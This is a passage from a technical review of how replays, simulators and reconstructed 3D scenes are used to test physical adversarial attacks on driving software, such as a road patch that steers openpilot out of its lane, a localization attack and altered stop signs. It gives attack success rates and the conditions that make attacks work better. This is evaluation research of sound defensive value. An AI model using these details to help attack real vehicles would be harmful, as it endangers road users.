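where $m$ is the car's mass, $v_y$ its sideways speed, $\omega$ its heading rate and $I$ its resistance to turning. $F_f$ and $F_r$ are the sideways forces at the front and rear axles, which lie at distances $l_f$ and $l_r$ from the centre of gravity.

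A linear tyre model makes the force proportional to the slip angle $\alpha$, so $F = C_\alpha\,\alpha$. This works for small slip angles, but a real tyre eventually reaches the limit of its grip. The widely used Magic Formula includes that limit:

$$F = D\sin\!\big(C\arctan(B\alpha - E(B\alpha - \arctan B\alpha))\big), \qquad D = \mu F_z$$

Engineers fit $B$, $C$ and $E$ to measurements of the tyre. $F_z$ is the weight on the tyre and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, so the maximum sideways force falls as the road becomes more slippery.

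To see how much this detail improves the predictions, Aertssen, van Alen and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models*, drove a Nissan Leaf with a positioning system accurate to one centimetre. Every 100 milliseconds, they started three models from the car's measured state and had them predict its path over the next five seconds, using the measured steering and speed. The table gives the typical sideways error (root mean square) in metres:

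| Manoeuvre | Kinematic | Linear tyres | Magic Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight at 4 m/s | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Circle, sideways acceleration 1.5 m/s² | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Circle, 4 m/s² | 1.21 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Circle, 6 m/s² | 2.94 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Roundabout, approached at 16 m/s | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

On the two faster circles, the kinematic model predicted too tight a turn because the real car understeered. Its front tyres slipped, so it turned less than its wheels pointed. The most detailed model was no better than the linear one, and clearly worse on the fastest circle. Aertssen and colleagues attribute this partly to the assumption that the road had the same friction as their tyre test machine.

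The tests went up to only 16 metres per second, but the linear model's equations suggest what happens at higher speeds. In a steady turn, they reduce to

$$\omega = \frac{v\,\delta}{L + Kv^2}, \qquad K = \frac{m}{L}\left(\frac{l_r}{C_{\alpha,r\!\!\!\!\phantom{f}}^{\,\text{front}}} - \frac{l_f}{C_{\alpha}^{\,\text{rear}}}\right)$$

With the Leaf's measured values, $K$ is about 0.0063. At 20 metres per second, the car turns only 52% as fast as the kinematic model predicts. The difference is greater in the first second, while the tyre forces build up. In that second, holding the steering wheel at 5 degrees would move the Leaf's rear axle 0.13 metres sideways, compared with 0.40 metres in the kinematic model. The 0.13 metres is, by coincidence, close to the direct conversion's 0.11 metres, but after two seconds the Leaf would have moved 0.68 metres, three times as far as the direct conversion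 predicts.

The example above weakens a common rule of thumb. According to *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving*, the kinematic model is suitable for planning as long as the sideways acceleration stays below $0.5\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient of the road and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. On a dry road, this limit is about 4.9 metres per second squared. The sideways acceleration in the example is far lower, yet the predicted shift is wrong by a factor of three. An error of 27 centimetres may not matter to a planner that recalculates its path many times a second, but it is almost the entire shift that the road patch attack requires on a local road.

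The road patch's main result would probably still hold after the correction. If openpilot steered the Leaf at its maximum rate at 20 metres per second, the car would cross the two thresholds after about 1.1 and 1.5 seconds, compared with 0.8 and 1.0 in the kinematic model. Both times are well within 2.5 seconds. However, the replay's average of 0.9 seconds may be too short. The attack took longer on both roads in the simulator, which models tyre forces, although the car there also had to travel far enough to hit something.

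Friction matters when the required force approaches the tyres' limit. A car that moves 0.735 metres sideways in 0.9 seconds must reach a sideways acceleration of at least 1.8 metres per second squared, or 5.4 if the acceleration rises steadily from zero. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, the total grip allows only 3.9. The car might leave the lane more slowly than the replay predicts, or it might skid, which the bicycle model cannot represent. FusionRipper usually moves the car gradually, so friction should matter little until the wheels leave the pavement.

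Friction matters more for attacks that hide an obstacle or a stop sign, because the car then has to brake late. The shortest braking distance is $v^2/(2\mu g)$. From 20 metres per second, it is about 20 metres with a friction coefficient of 1 and 51 metres with 0.4. Slippery roads also lengthened the braking distance more at higher speeds in *VehDyn* (2026), a set of driving simulations that combines CARLA with the vehicle model CarSim. An attack that delays detection by a second could therefore be harmless on a dry road but cause a crash on a wet one.

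### How the road patch was tested against motion errors

Because a real car would not follow the predicted path exactly, Sato and colleagues added random errors to the car's sideways position and heading while designing the patches. They then tested the finished patches in two ways.

In one test, they disturbed the car's position in every 10-millisecond step. An earlier study had measured an average error of about 8 centimetres for the kinematic model when the controller ran every 100 milliseconds, and Sato and colleagues scaled this down to 0.8 centimetres per step. They then drew random errors of up to 1.2, 2.4, 4.8 or 9.6 centimetres, separately for the sideways and forward directions:

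| Largest error per step | Typical distance from the planned path | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 cm | 34 cm | 97.5% |
| 2.4 cm | 40 cm | 97.5% |
| 4.8 cm | 54 cm | 97.5% |
| 9.6 cm | 100 cm | 95.0% |

The other test started the car from 27 positions, combining three distances from the patch with nine sideways positions between the edges of the lane, and added random errors of up to 2.4 centimetres per step. The attack succeeded in 88% to 100% of the scenarios, depending on the starting position. The success rate was lowest when the car started near the edge of the lane, and the distance from the patch made almost no difference. The figure of at least 95% therefore applies only to the first test.

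These disturbances are large, but they are random and average zero, so they partly cancel. After a hundred steps, random errors of up to 2.4 centimetres each typically add up to about 14 centimetres, whereas a constant error of 0.8 centimetres per step would add up to 80 centimetres.

Understeer is an error of this kind because it makes the car turn less than predicted in every step. A wrong steering ratio or a delayed response would also have a consistent effect. A better test would reduce the car's steering response by a third or a half and add a delay, for attacks in both directions. The bicycle model could simulate this without new recordings.

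The tests also kept the car at the speed limit, so they don't cover braking by the cruise control or the driver. Braking shifts weight to the front tyres and uses some of the grip needed for steering, and the bicycle model leaves out both effects. The tests did not include wet roads or hard swerves either. The successful simulator runs provide some independent evidence, because LGSVL models the contact between tyres and road. But openpilot used the RAV4's parameters while LGSVL moved its own built-in vehicle, so the runs don't show how a RAV4 would respond.

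### Whether simulators predict real motion better

A detailed model should be more accurate, but only if its parameters are right. Sagmeister and colleagues tested this with data from an autonomous race car that reached 267 kilometres per hour on the Monza circuit in 2023. They ran the car's control software with a detailed vehicle model and with seven variations of it, 30 times each, and compared how far the car strayed from its planned path.

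On average, the detailed model's largest deviation was within about 0.1 metres of the real car's. Merging the left and right wheels, using linear tyres or simplifying the tyre formula led to errors of 0.3 to 0.4 metres, more than 40% of the real value. Removing the steering and engine delays hardly changed the largest deviation, but it affected the car's path even in gentle driving, whereas most other simplifications mattered less at lower acceleration.

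Near the car's limits, reducing tyre grip by 10% changed the path more than 18 times as much as any simplification of the model. Except for the version with reduced grip, the models also tended to underestimate the real car's deviations. If this holds for ordinary cars, a simulator with too much grip would make the car look easier to control, and an attack less dangerous, than they really are.

Sagmeister and colleagues advise against linear tyre models, while Aertssen and colleagues consider them the best compromise for their tests. They probably disagree because their cars were driven differently. The Leaf's tyres mostly stayed in the range where force is proportional to slip, while the race car reached sideways accelerations of 15 metres per second squared. Most of the attacks discussed here would fall closer to the Leaf's range.

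Other studies show how much a simulator's result depends on its setup:

- In *R-CARLA* (2025), the lap time of a simulated go-kart differed from the real one by 5.48 seconds with CARLA's standard vehicle physics and by 1.03 seconds with a replacement model.
- *High-Fidelity Multi-Body Simulator for Autonomous Racing* (2026) matched a real lap of 58.763 seconds to within 0.07 seconds. Part of this agreement came from two errors that offset each other, a weaker simulated engine and a drivetrain that delivered too much torque.
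- *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) found almost the same peak sideslip, the angle between a car's heading and its direction of travel, in simulation (85 degrees) and on a real vehicle (87.6). The simulated car, however, turned at up to 208 degrees per second and the real one at only 40.

A simulator can therefore match the real car on one measure and be far off on another. For a lane-departure attack, the useful comparison is how far the car moves sideways in the first one or two seconds after a steering command at the speed of the attack, which neither lap time nor peak angle measures.

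Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, came closer to such a comparison by sending identical commands to a small model car and its simulated copy. The simulated car's turning radius was 45% too small to the left but only 14% too small to the right. The real car apparently steered differently to each side, which the simulation did not reproduce. An attack that steered the car left would have looked much more effective in the simulator than on the real car.

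Feedback can hide errors in the motion model. When the team gave the driving software the true positions of the obstacles, the simulated and real paths differed by only 0.25 metres, and every run succeeded. The software used the car's position to correct its course, so these errors had little effect. An attack on localization or lane detection falsifies the information needed for these corrections. A close match between simulated and real driving without an attack is therefore weak evidence that they would match under attack.

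Driving software may also depend on the motion model used to train it. *SceneFactory* (2026) trained a driving program in a simulation based on the kinematic bicycle model, where it completed all its drives. In an otherwise identical simulation with tyre slip and suspension, it completed only 47.3%. Neither test used a real car, but the program could have crashed in the second simulation without an attack.

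Few studies connect these errors to the outcome of a test. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, only 61 reported measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety. *DynLimit* (2026), a benchmark for driving near the limits of grip, treats the vehicle model, the steering and braking response and the simulation settings as part of the measurement, to be reported with the result.

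Attack researchers could also check their motion model before using it. If a recording includes the steering angle, they can feed the original steering into the model from many starting points, as Aertssen and colleagues did, and measure how far the predicted path strays from the recorded one within 2.5 seconds. A lane departure of 0.285 metres would be credible if this error were a few centimetres, but not if it were 20 centimetres.

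## How each method handles camera images and perception

Once the motion model has moved the car, the driving software needs sensor data from the new position. Shen and colleagues left Apollo's perception module out of their FusionRipper replay, which avoided most of this problem. The road patch replay ran openpilot's lane detector on real images that a program had shifted to match the car's movement. Simulators render new images from scratch.

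### Tests without perception

Shen and colleagues left perception out because Apollo relies on localization alone to detect when the car is leaving the road. According to their paper, most Level 4 systems do the same, and even a perfect obstacle detector would not stop such a car from driving over a kerb.

This is a good reason when measuring how far the car deviates, but a weaker one when judging whether it crashes, because perception detects barriers and oncoming trucks. A car that brakes for one might stop before it reaches the required deviation. In the two simulator runs, however, perception did not prevent either crash.

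The reason also applies only to software that doesn't check its position against the camera. During the attack, localization places the car in the middle of the lane while the camera image shows it crossing the line. Shen and colleagues suggested using this mismatch as a defence. At the time, Apollo used lane detection only to calibrate its camera, and Autoware did not use it at all.

*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) presents a defence against sideways attacks on localization. On recorded sensor data, it detected these attacks accurately and in time, and it could then stop the car within its lane. It was also tested with closed-loop control on two open-source driving systems, in simulation and in the physical world. A replay without perception can't test this kind of defence, so FusionRipper's success rates don't carry over to a car that has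 one.

### Laser scans from the old position

The FusionRipper replay shifts the position from laser matching but leaves the lidar scans as they were recorded on the original drive. Adding perception to the replay would first require changing those scans.

Suppose a barrier stands 3 metres to the left of the lane centre. The attack has pushed the car 1 metre to the left, while the position estimate is still at the centre. A real lidar would measure 2 metres to the barrier, so the software would place the barrier 2 metres from the lane centre. As the car drifted further, the barrier would seem to move into the lane, and the planner might brake. The recorded scan still shows the barrier at 3 metres, which matches the false position estimate. In replay, the barrier would therefore give the planner no reason to brake, and the attack could look more dangerous than it is.

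A simulator avoids this contradiction by calculating a new scan at every step, following each laser beam from the car's current position to the first surface it hits. But virtual surfaces are usually simpler than real ones. A hedge may consist of a few flat panels, and a car window may stop a beam that would pass through real glass. A detector trained on real scans may then miss an object or detect it more easily than it would in reality.

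The simplification probably helps laser matching if the stored map comes from the same virtual world, because the scan and the map then contain the same surfaces. That would make the car's position estimate more certain than on a real road and FusionRipper less effective.

### What shifting a recorded image distorts

The road patch replay projects each camera image onto the ground, shifts it and projects it back. This is exact for marks on a flat road, but the program treats everything in the image as if it were painted on the road. Take a camera at height $h$ and a point at height $z$ on an object $d$ metres ahead. The line from the camera through this point meets the ground at a distance of

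$$D = \frac{d\,h}{h - z}$$

The program therefore treats the point as a mark on the road $D$ metres ahead. If the car moves sideways by $s$, the point should move across the image by $fs/d$ pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. The program moves it by only $fs/D$, which is the correct shift multiplied by $(h-z)/h$.

With a camera 1.2 metres above the road, a vehicle ahead appears to lean because its bumper, at a height of 0.6 metres, moves half as far as it should, and the parts above the bumper move even less.

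Lane lines have this problem only where the road isn't flat. If the road 30 metres ahead is 20 centimetres higher than the plane under the car, the lines there move 17% too little. After a drift of 28.5 centimetres, the threshold for a local road, they would appear where they should after a drift of 24 centimetres. openpilot would then steer back slightly too little, and the attack would look slightly stronger than it is. Where the road drops below the plane, the lines would move too far and the attack would look slightly weaker.

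Stretching also causes errors, because one pixel covers much more road in the distance than nearby. With a focal length of 900 pixels and the same camera height, a row of pixels covers about 9 centimetres of road at a distance of 10 metres and 1.5 metres at 40 metres. A purely sideways shift needs little stretching because it only slides each row along. But if the simulated car gets ahead of the recording, the program has to enlarge distant parts of the road, which look blurred because the camera never recorded the detail. This probably happened to some extent, because the replay assumed that the car drove at the speed limit, and the recorded driver may have been slower.

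Shifting an image leaves blank areas at its edges. These do not affect openpilot, because its lane detector uses only the central region, but they could affect a network that uses the whole image.

These errors are unlikely to change the main conclusion about the road patch, because the car had to move less than a metre and the attack had time to spare. They could matter for an attack that barely succeeds, for a hilly road, or for a pattern on the back of a vehicle, since it does not lie on the ground. To measure the errors, researchers could drive the same road twice, half a metre apart, then shift one recording by half a metre and compare openpilot's steering on the two recordings.

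### The pasted patch and the printed one

The team marked the patch's position by hand in each frame of the replay, and a program drew the patch there. *ALLUDE* (2026), a system for testing attacks in rendered scenes, addresses two weaknesses of this kind of digital pasting. An error of a couple of pixels can make a patch look drastically different from one frame to the next, although a real patch would look consistent. The pasted pattern also doesn't respond properly to the light in the scene.

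With the example camera, an error of two pixel rows would move the far end of a road patch by about 3 metres if that end is 40 metres away, but by less than 20 centimetres if it is 10 metres away.

Sato and colleagues checked the pasting step with a 1:12 scale model road. They printed the road surface and a patch on paper, and mounted openpilot's own camera device on a tripod in the position it would have in a Toyota RAV4. At full size, the patch would be 4.8 metres wide and 12 metres long. Because the camera stood still, the team compared openpilot's requested steering angles rather than the car's path. Openpilot requested 23.4 degrees to the left with the digital patch and 24.5 degrees to the left with the printed one, a difference of 4.7%. Without a patch, it requested 0.9 degrees to the right.

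The team repeated the test in 12 lighting conditions, from 15 to 1,210 lux. In the 10 brightest, the requested angle was between 23.9 and 24.5 degrees. It fell to 20.7 degrees at 160 lux and 20.2 at 15 lux. The team suspects that the camera's automatic exposure kept most of the images similar. Moving the camera to 45 positions in front of the patch gave angles between 23 and 26 degrees.

None of these differences would affect the car much. Because of openpilot's steering limit, even a request for 20.2 degrees keeps the wheel turning at full speed for 0.8 seconds, almost as long as the attack needs.

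The test is good evidence that printing and photographing the patch do not destroy its effect, but it covers only part of the range of daylight. Its brightest condition corresponds to midday under an overcast sky, and bright sunlight is about 90 times brighter. The camera was static, so the test also left out motion blur. Because openpilot's detector carries information from each frame to the next, a steady view of the patch may affect it differently from the changing view from an approaching car.

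### Why rendered images can mislead in either direction

A real car's perception network learns mostly from photographs of real roads. Rendered images have different textures, light and noise, and the network may perform worse on them. Even an unaltered stop sign may then be so hard to detect that a small disturbance hides it, and the simulator exaggerates the attack. But a virtual road can also be cleaner than a real one, with sharp edges and no dirt or clutter, which makes the sign easier to detect and the attack look weaker.

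A simulator may also change how the attack's pattern looks. In CARLA, Wong and colleagues still saw small colour differences in their patches after switching off the lighting effects on them. Sato and colleagues had to adjust the greys of the road patch for LGSVL.

Small errors in detection can have a large effect on the driving because of the tracker. In the stop-sign tests of the 2022 survey, the tracker deleted a sign after 40 consecutive frames (two seconds) without a detection. If the detector finds an altered sign in 20% of frames, and each frame is independent, the chance that it misses the sign in a given series of 40 frames is about 1 in 7,500. If rendering lowers the detection rate to 2%, the chance is 45%. The attack's component-level success rate would rise only from 80% to 98%, but the car would go from almost always stopping to often running the sign.

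Several recent studies have found gaps between rendered and real images. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025), the public versions of two common object detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, performed worse on images from CARLA. The researchers therefore trained both detectors on CARLA images before testing attacks, so that they would not mistake trouble with rendered images for an effect of the attack. However, the detectors they tested are not the ones that would run in a car, and may be more or less vulnerable.

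*NeuralSRender* (2026) measured the gap in the other direction, by training networks on rendered images and testing them on real ones. It used a generative video model to make scenes from CARLA look more real. An object detector reached an AP50 of 35.1 on real photographs after training on the original CARLA images, and 40.6 after training on the converted ones. AP50 is a detection score from 0 to 100 that counts a detection as correct if it overlaps the real object enough. A second network, which labels every pixel of an image, improved from 32.4 to 40.8 on a similar scale.

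A simpler version of the conversion, guided only by distances in the scene, raised the pixel-labelling score to 37.4 but lowered the detection score to 30.9. The same change to the images can therefore narrow the gap for one perception task and widen it for another. Since *NeuralSRender* concerns training, it is only indirect evidence of how a network trained on real roads behaves in a simulator.

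Perception scores can also miss problems that affect driving. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a driving model, trained only on real data, on views rendered from reconstructions of recorded scenes. Between two stages of the test, the model's perception score changed little while its planning score dropped more. The paper attributes the drop mainly to the planner's sensitivity to unfamiliar situations, not to rendering flaws. For an attack study, a good match in detection scores therefore does not guarantee a good match in driving.

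More realistic images should still help. In *Cam2Sim*, the driving model DAVE-2 drove more like it had on the real road when it received images from a reconstructed scene than when it received standard simulator images. However, Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that methods for making images more realistic can introduce false details. This is a particular risk in attack research, because a model that alters the image could also smooth away the attacker's pattern, making the attack fail for a reason that doesn't exist on the road.

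### A stop sign on a real road and in the simulator

In their 2022 survey, Shen, Wang and colleagues compared simulated and real camera images of an attack. They chose ShapeShifter, the only one of their three stop-sign attacks that had made the simulated car run the sign. They fixed a printed copy of the altered sign to a portable stop sign on a closed dead-end road and drove towards it at 10 miles per hour, starting 300 feet (91 metres) away. A phone on the windscreen filmed 20 drives, with the sign in different places. They then recorded one drive in the LGSVL simulator on a similar road.

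For every frame, the object detector gave a confidence score for the stop sign. The correlation between the scores in the simulated drive and those in each real drive averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80. Since 0.5 is a common threshold for a strong correlation, the team concluded that the simulator was accurate enough for this type of attack.

The detector's confidence rose and fell at similar points in both settings, with an average correlation of 0.75. This is weaker support than it seems, because the simulated scores account for a little over half of the variation in the real ones (0.75² = 0.56), and part of the agreement could come from the car approaching the sign. The sign grows in the image in every drive, which probably raises the confidence with or without an attack. A comparison with an ordinary sign would have shown by how much.

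Correlation also ignores constant differences. If every simulated score were 0.2 lower than the real one, the correlation would be the same, but the detector would miss more signs in simulation because it reports only objects above a fixed confidence, here 0.3. Comparing the longest run of missed frames in each drive would be more useful, since that determines whether the tracker drops the sign. The team also tested only one speed and did not let the driving software control the real car.

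Shen, Wang and colleagues compared detection rates for the attacks they rebuilt. ShapeShifter fooled the detector in 12 of 15 combinations of distance and angle in the simulator, and in 11 of 15 in the original physical study. For another attack, RP2, the rate was 66.4% of frames in the simulator and 63.5% in the original outdoor test. The results match closely, but they are averages over many frames.

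### Real detection rates in a simulated drive

A later study avoided rendering the sign at all. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues measured how often detectors missed real altered signs, and used these rates in a simulator. They worked as follows:

1. They printed full-size stop signs for five combinations of attack and detector.
2. They placed each sign at the side of a real road and filmed it with a phone from 45 metres to 4 metres away, in the direction in which a car would drive.
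3. They divided this distance into nine ranges and calculated the detection rate in each from at least 400 frames.
4. In LGSVL, they took the true position of the stop sign from the simulator and deleted it at random, according to the rate measured at that distance.
5. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Apollo and standard controllers, which drove the car.

The tests covered each combination at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, with ten runs per speed from different starting positions. The detectors missed the altered signs in 5.2% to 71.2% of cases, averaging about 45%, but the car never ran a sign. In every run, the tracker had registered the sign before the car had to brake.

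The component-level rates also overstate what the attacks did to the detectors. The highest one, 71.2%, belongs to RP2 and the detector YOLOv2. The study's measurements for this pair are:

| Distance | Ordinary sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m (four ranges) | 0% | 0% |

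The 71.2% is the average miss rate over the nine ranges. By the same calculation, YOLOv2 missed the ordinary sign 66.4% of the time, because it could not detect any stop sign beyond 20 metres. The attack added only about five percentage points, and between 10 and 20 metres the model detected the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

The camera's position also made a large difference. When Wang and colleagues repeated RP2's original outdoor test, in which the camera moves straight towards the sign, the attack succeeded in 61.0% of frames within about 9 metres, close to both the original result and the simulator's. With the sign at the roadside, it succeeded in only 10.0% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. In this case, using an unrealistic viewpoint changed the result much more than using a simulator did.

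The finding that no attack worked depends partly on how hard the car brakes. The braking distances in the main experiment, such as 15 metres at 30 miles per hour, correspond to hard braking at about 6 metres per second squared. In a later test at 35 miles per hour, Wang and colleagues also tried gentler braking, at 3.4 metres per second squared, using Apollo's and Autoware's tracker settings. The car then had to react to the sign from further away, where YOLOv5 detected it less reliably. An attack that had never succeeded under hard braking made the car run the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's settings and 50% with Autoware's.

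Altered stop signs can still be dangerous. Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks for the distances at which a missed detection affects braking, which raised the share of runs in which the car ran the sign by about 70 percentage points on average. Another attack, a T-shirt pattern that hides a pedestrian, caused collisions in about 47% of simulated runs without any redesign.

The method avoids the rendering gap but assumes that misses are independent from frame to frame. For each frame, the simulator randomly determines whether the detector finds the sign. On a real road, misses probably come in clusters, because consecutive frames show the sign from almost the same angle and in the same light. Longer series of misses would make the tracker drop the sign more often, so the simulation may understate the danger. The team filmed in sunny weather and with a phone instead of a car's camera,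 which could shift the detection rates in either direction. They could have tested the effect of clustering without another road trial by feeding the tracker the detections from the original videos in their recorded order.

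## Building test scenes from recordings

Scene reconstruction attempts to combine the real roads of shifted recordings with the free movement of a conventional simulator. Shifted recordings only show the road from close to the recording car's path, and conventional simulators use virtual roads. In scene reconstruction, a program learns a three-dimensional model of a street from recorded sensor data, and can then render what a camera would see from positions the recording car never reached.

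### How a drive becomes a three-dimensional scene

Most current systems use 3D Gaussian splatting, a method from 2023. It builds a scene out of a very large number of soft, partly transparent ellipsoids. The name comes from the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, because each ellipsoid is densest at its centre and fades outwards. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ReconDrive*, describe a Gaussian by five properties:

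- the position of its centre
- its size along each of three axes, so that it can be a flat disc on the road or a thin needle along a pole
- its rotation
- its opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid)
- its colour, which can vary with the viewing direction, as on shiny paint

To render an image, the program places a virtual camera in the scene and projects every ellipsoid onto the image as a soft-edged blot, or splat. It sorts the splats by distance and blends them from front to back. The colour of a pixel is

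$$C = \sum_i c_i\, a_i \prod_{j<i} (1 - a_j)$$

where $c_i$ is the colour of splat $i$ and $a_i$ its opacity at that pixel. Suppose a dark grey splat (0.2 on a scale from black to white) with an opacity of 0.6 lies in front of a white one (1.0) with an opacity of 0.5. Together they contribute 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.32, and whatever lies behind them supplies the remaining fifth of the pixel's colour.

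The program finds the properties of the Gaussians by trial and correction:

1. It starts with a rough set of points, often from lidar.
2. It renders the scene from the position of a camera in the recording.
3. It compares the result with the photograph taken there.
4. It changes the Gaussians slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats the process with other photographs until the images match well.

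Other vehicles move during a recording, so Yu and colleagues give each Gaussian on a vehicle a velocity, which shifts its centre over time.

Fitting a scene this way can take hours. *Instant NuRec* (2026), a method from NVIDIA, uses a neural network trained on about 40,000 driving clips to predict the Gaussians directly. It turns 10 to 20 seconds of driving into a scene in about 1.5 seconds, with separate layers for fixed objects, moving objects and the sky. This speed matters more to a company that wants to rebuild thousands of drives than to a researcher who wants to test one attack on one road.

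When the car leaves its recorded path, a motion model calculates its new position and the program renders the scene from there. Because each Gaussian has a distance from the camera, a lamp post 10 metres away correctly moves four times as far across the image as a house 40 metres away. Simple image warping shifts anything above the road by the wrong amount.

The photographs don't fully determine the scene, however. A Gaussian at the wrong distance can match every recorded image and still look wrong from the side. This is most likely for objects straight ahead, which hardly move across the image as the car drives towards them, so the photographs contain little information about their distance. Lidar measurements reduce the problem.

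### Putting a patch into a reconstructed scene

Researchers often design a patch on a single photograph of the target, called the anchor view. To test whether the patch works from other viewpoints, they need to transfer it into the three-dimensional scene. Yuan and Zhang (2026) developed a way to do this in *AdvScene*.

Many arrangements of Gaussians would reproduce the anchor view, but some would look wrong from other positions. For example, a coloured film floating between the camera and the sign would appear to slide off the sign as soon as the camera moved. Existing tools for editing reconstructed scenes often use generative models, which aim to make edits look plausible to people. A patch must be reproduced more accurately than that, because small changes in its colours or edges can determine whether it fools a network.

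Recolouring the Gaussians that already form the sign would keep the patch on its surface. But the program chose their number and size to reproduce a plain sign, so they may be too coarse for a detailed pattern. New, smaller Gaussians can reproduce the pattern but may drift off the surface. Yuan and Zhang therefore combine the two:

1. They fit a plane to the front of the sign and place many new Gaussians on it.
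2. They let the program change the colour and opacity of the old Gaussians under the patch, but not their position or shape.
3. They let it change the new Gaussians' colour, opacity, size and position, with strict limits on how far each can move from its starting point.
4. In the anchor view, they penalize differences from the attack image inside the patch and any change to the scene outside it.
5. They also render the scene from other positions and penalize changes outside the area that the patch covers there.

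Step 5 prevents stray blots in the scene, but it can't confirm that the patch looks right from the side, because the program has no photographs of it from these other positions.

### The operational envelope

With the patch in place, Yuan and Zhang measure where it works instead of reporting a single success rate. They call the result the operational envelope:

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta) = 1\}$$

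$\theta$ is a viewing condition, $\Theta$ is the set of all conditions under study, and $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A condition consists of nine numbers, three for the direction in which the camera points, three for its position relative to the target, and three for its zoom and the horizontal and vertical shift of the image.

The team tested 91 values of each parameter with three slightly different variants, for a total of 2,457 views per scene. Because these sweeps change one parameter at a time, they show how far the camera can move back or to the side before the patch fails, but little about the two movements combined. A car approaching a roadside sign changes its distance and viewing angle at the same time.

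For attacks that only have to make a network miss or misclassify an object, the team subtracts the failure rate without the patch from the rate with it. This avoids the inflated miss rates of the stop-sign study by Wang, Luo and colleagues.

### How well the reconstruction matched real photographs

To validate the method, Yuan and Zhang built seven real scenes, three with a road sign as the target and four with an everyday object such as a laptop or a book. They reconstructed each scene without a patch, designed a patch to make an image classifier report a chosen wrong label, and transferred it into the reconstruction. They also printed the patch, attached it to the real object and photographed it from many positions, taking an average of about 305 images per scene. They then estimated the camera position of each photograph and rendered the reconstruction from the same position.

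For comparison, they warped the flat patch to fit each viewing position and pasted it into a render of the clean scene. The table gives the attack's success rate in per cent:

| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | Warped patch | Patch in reconstructed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.57 | 50.02 | 58.55 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22 | 57.66 | 31.71 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19 | 59.85 | 0.00 |
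| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.71 | 44.47 | 63.74 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96 | 47.19 | 53.40 |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89 | 55.60 | 61.63 |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.70 | 13.89 | 42.17 |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24 | 8.33 | 34.79 |
| All | All | 45.26 | 51.72 | 45.96 |

The paper defines agreement as 100% minus the difference between the real and simulated success rates. Over all images, agreement is 99.30% for the reconstructed scene and 93.54% for the warped patch. The warped patch differs most clearly from the real one at close range and a steep angle, where the real patch almost never worked but the warped one succeeded about 60% of the time. Warping can keep a patch readable when a real one would be too foreshortened to have an effect.

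The 99.30% overstates the reconstructed scene's agreement because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the total. The average agreement over the eight rows is 93.7% for the reconstructed scene and 81.0% for the warped patch, so the reconstruction's advantage is larger than the totals suggest. The rates also don't show whether the attack succeeded on the same images in both settings.

Beyond three metres, the reconstruction overestimated the attack's effect by 15 to 17 percentage points, and simple warping was closer to the real result. Yuan and Zhang suggest that reconstruction and position errors matter more when the target covers fewer pixels. They therefore restrict their later analysis to near and medium distances.

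A car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to stop even with hard braking, so an attack on a stop sign has to work well beyond the range in which the method was most accurate. The team also tested 28 street scenes from Waymo's public driving recordings, but a camera on a car rarely comes within three metres of a roadside sign, so the physical validation provides little support for the success rates in those scenes.

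The general patterns are more credible. In the street scenes and in 59 scenes of everyday objects, attacks worked best near the anchor view and weakened as the camera moved away. Larger patches worked better but failed at similar distances and angles. In the street scenes the envelope was lopsided because a car passes a sign on one side. The same patch had different envelopes against two object detectors, so success in the anchor view doesn't show which detector is more vulnerable on the road.

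The method covers flat, printed patches in mostly static scenes, without changes in weather, shadows or motion blur. It tests image classifiers and object detectors, so it is a component-level evaluation. Researchers could extend it by rendering the frames of a car's approach in order and feeding the detections to a tracker and planner. That would show whether the detector misses a stop sign in enough consecutive frames for the car to run it.

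### Rendering the car's possible positions in advance

A full closed-loop test needs a new image after every decision. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* avoids this by rendering a limited set of views before its two-stage test begins.

In the first stage, the driving software receives real recorded images and plans a path for the next four seconds. A controller and a kinematic bicycle model simulate the car following this path without further input from the software, and the simulated drive receives a driving score, $s_1$. Nearby vehicles react to the car using a simple rule for keeping their distance.

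The second stage uses the rendered views, which lie around the point that the human driver reached after four seconds. They are 0.5 metres apart sideways, up to 2 metres on each side, and 5 metres apart along the road. The software plans a new path from each view, and each path receives its own score, $s_2^i$. The total score is

$$s = s_1 \sum_i \hat{w}_i\, s_2^i, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

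where $\hat{x}$ is the point at which the car ended the first stage, $x_i$ is the position of view $i$, and $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. The weights $\hat{w}_i$ are the $w_i$ scaled to add up to 1. Views close to where the car would have ended up therefore count most.

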